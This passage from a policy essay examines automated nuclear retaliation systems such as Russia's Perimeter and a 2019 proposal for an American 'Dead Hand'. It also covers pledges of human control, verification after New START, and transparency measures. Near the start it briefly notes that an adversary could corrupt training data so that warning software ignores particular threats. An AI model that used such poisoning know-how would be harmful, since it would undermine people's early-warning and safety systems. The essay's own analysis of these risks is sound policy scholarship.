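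AI might make warnings more accurate and reduce false alarms. However, real training data are scarce, and Mennesson and Harjani point out that an enemy could corrupt the data so that software ignores particular threats. They also expect operators under pressure to trust the software's recommendation too readily because it looks more objective than a colleague's opinion. A leader who relied on that recommendation would still be making a human decision, and so would not break the promise that the five states share.

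### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists who worked in military education and research, argued on War on the Rocks that the United States needed a dead hand of its own, which even the narrow promise would probably forbid. They thought hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would leave a president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. They proposed an AI-based system, with responses that leaders had selected in advance, to detect an attack, decide and direct the forces quickly enough to keep up.

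Lowther and McGiffin's design solves a different problem from Perimeter, despite a name that suggests a copy. Perimeter is for retaliation after the explosions, when the leaders may be dead. Lowther and McGiffin were worried about the minutes before impact, when the leaders are alive but might respond too slowly. A system that had to act within those minutes could not wait for an explosion to confirm the attack, so it would lose the condition that protects Perimeter from most false alarms.

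Luke O'Brien replied on the same website in September 2019 that the United States should continue to rule out a dead hand of its own. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, also rejected the idea that month. He was one of the department's strongest advocates of AI, but he opposed using it in nuclear command and control.

Another objection to Lowther and McGiffin's proposal is that the United States keeps some of its submarines hidden at sea, where a surprise attack on its territory would not destroy them. The country could still retaliate after losing the chance to fire its land-based missiles, provided that somebody with authority survives and can reach the submarines. Better communications and a reliable line of succession would make this retaliation more dependable without relying on software to recognise a nuclear attack. Lowther and McGiffin were right that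 short warning puts pressure on a president, but their solution would have removed the president's judgement in order to protect his ability to respond.

"America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" proposed an automated nuclear response system for the United States in 2019. Three years later, the United States promised human control over all critical actions in nuclear use. That promise rules out a system that serious people have advocated, but it required no change in policy because the American government had never adopted the idea.

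### What outsiders can check

Outsiders have learned a lot about Perimeter from satellite images, procurement records and treaty data, but they cannot tell from these sources whether an officer must release the launch order. That requirement may depend on a single connection or software setting, which a crew could change after an inspector left.

The same difficulty applies to AI in general. According to ORF, non-nuclear states are concerned that nobody can easily verify how far the nuclear powers have integrated AI. Even the owner of a system may struggle to verify it. Mennesson and Harjani note that these systems are isolated and opaque by design, which makes it harder to check whether someone has tampered with a model.

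New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each government had to report twice a year what it kept at each base, notify the other of changes, and accept up to 18 inspections a year. Each also had to avoid interfering with the other's monitoring satellites and send experts to a joint commission.

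Much of New START's verification had stopped before the treaty expired. Inspections ceased in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and withheld its data. The expiry removed the treaty's limits and the legal duty to resume verification. This makes missile forces, perhaps including command missiles, harder to count. It does not make the launch procedure harder to check, because New START gave inspectors access to missiles and launchers but never to the launch logic of a command post.

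Four measures could tell outsiders more, though none would settle which mode a bunker is in.

Russia could publish its doctrine on what happens after the president's death. In resolution 80/23, the Assembly already asks for policies on systems that use AI. A useful text would name who may then order a launch and state whether officers may refuse. It could leave out the number of explosions, the locations of the posts and anything else an attacker could exploit. Moscow might still decline to publish, because a written right to refuse would make retaliation look less certain. Publication also doesn't guarantee reassurance, since the rule North Korea published is alarming.

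**A declaration that automatic mode is not used** would be easier to write but impossible to verify. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin made a similarly unverifiable promise in January 1994, when they agreed to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries. Crews could have restored the old targets within minutes. The promise improved the political mood but had little effect on what the missiles could do.

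A promise about automatic mode might achieve somewhat more, because the forces would need orders and training to match it. An officer told to enable the mode would know that his government had promised not to use it, and he might eventually reveal the order, much as Khalin disclosed the two modes in a veterans' newspaper. Russia could object that the promise would confirm that the mode exists and would remove a doubt that helps to deter an attack. It could avoid the first problem by promising never to use such a mode, without saying whether it has one.

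Russia could also notify other countries of command-missile tests. Under a 1988 agreement, Russia and the United States already give each other at least a day's notice before launching intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to do so. The notice includes the date and the launch and impact areas, but not whether the missile carries a transmitter or whether its signal may launch a second missile, as in the test of November 1984. Including this information would make such a test less likely to look like the start of an attack.

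The notice would also have to reach the right people. Norway told Russia about its 1995 research rocket, but the message never got to the radar crews. Russia would probably object to labelling the tests because foreign intelligence services would then know which flights to record, and a recording could help them learn to jam the signal.

Expert exchanges have the best record, since much of what the public knows about Perimeter comes from conversations between Yarynich and foreign researchers. Serving officers have cooperated as well. On the last night of 1999, Russian and American officers watched missile-warning data together at an air force base in Colorado, in case the change of date caused false alarms. The two governments agreed the next year to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but they never opened it.

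Experts could compare what their countries mean by "control" and describe how crews should handle contradictory readings, without discussing codes or sites. The informal UN meeting on military AI that Klare describes was also open to non-governmental organisations, so similar meetings could provide a setting for these talks. Individual Russians would take a serious risk by taking part. Russian courts have given long treason sentences to scientists who worked on hypersonic flight and had contacts abroad, and retired missile officers would probably know about those cases.

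Other nuclear powers also have reasons to refuse. China, India and Pakistan have much smaller arsenals than Russia, so a hint about the location of a reserve post or communication link could do them more harm. Israel would have to admit that it has nuclear weapons. The United States might accept a rule for the last step but resist one for early warning, where it wants to use AI.

### A shallow agreement or a useful minimum

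The consensus is arguably shallow because nobody has tested it on an existing system. No government is known to have switched off equipment, rewritten an officer's orders or withdrawn a delegation of authority because it promised to keep humans in control of launch. Britain, for example, kept its letters of last resort. So far, the states that would have to change the most are those that declined to join the consensus.

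The recent history of landmines gives this reading some support. The ban on anti-personnel mines is a binding treaty, and its members destroyed stockpiles to comply, so it had passed a much harder test than the agreement on human control has. Yet Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, report that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had begun to withdraw from it, mostly citing defence needs and Russia's war against Ukraine. Finland promised not to deploy mines in peacetime. A similar promise about automatic retaliation would change almost nothing, since the system is meant to be off in peacetime anyway.

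On the other reading, a declared minimum is useful even if it is narrow. Officials who oppose a proposal like Lowther and McGiffin's can cite it, and a government that wants to adopt such a proposal would have to break its word publicly.

The American record offers modest support for this. Bjertén and Varella note that the United States voted for the UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and against it in 2025. In the same weeks of 2025, it joined Britain and France in renewing the promise of human control over nuclear use. The United States kept this promise even as it turned sharply against UN involvement in AI, which suggests that American officials think the promise serves their own interest. India's statement a year later shows that a country can abstain on an Assembly demand and still accept the principle of human control.

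The agreement on human control gives some protection against a new machine that would make the launch decision in place of a living president, because five governments have rejected that and none of them is known to want it. It gives very little protection when retaliation would come after the leaders are dead. The states with the most relevant arrangements haven't joined, the shared wording doesn't rule out a leader consenting to launch in advance, and outsiders can't inspect the last step before launch.

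The five governments could narrow that gap without inspections by each stating whether a rule its leaders approved before an attack counts as a human decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain could say no and still keep its letters of last resort, because a submarine commander has to judge whether the government still exists. If Russia also said no, it would be promising to keep an officer at Kosvinsky who is free not to turn the key.
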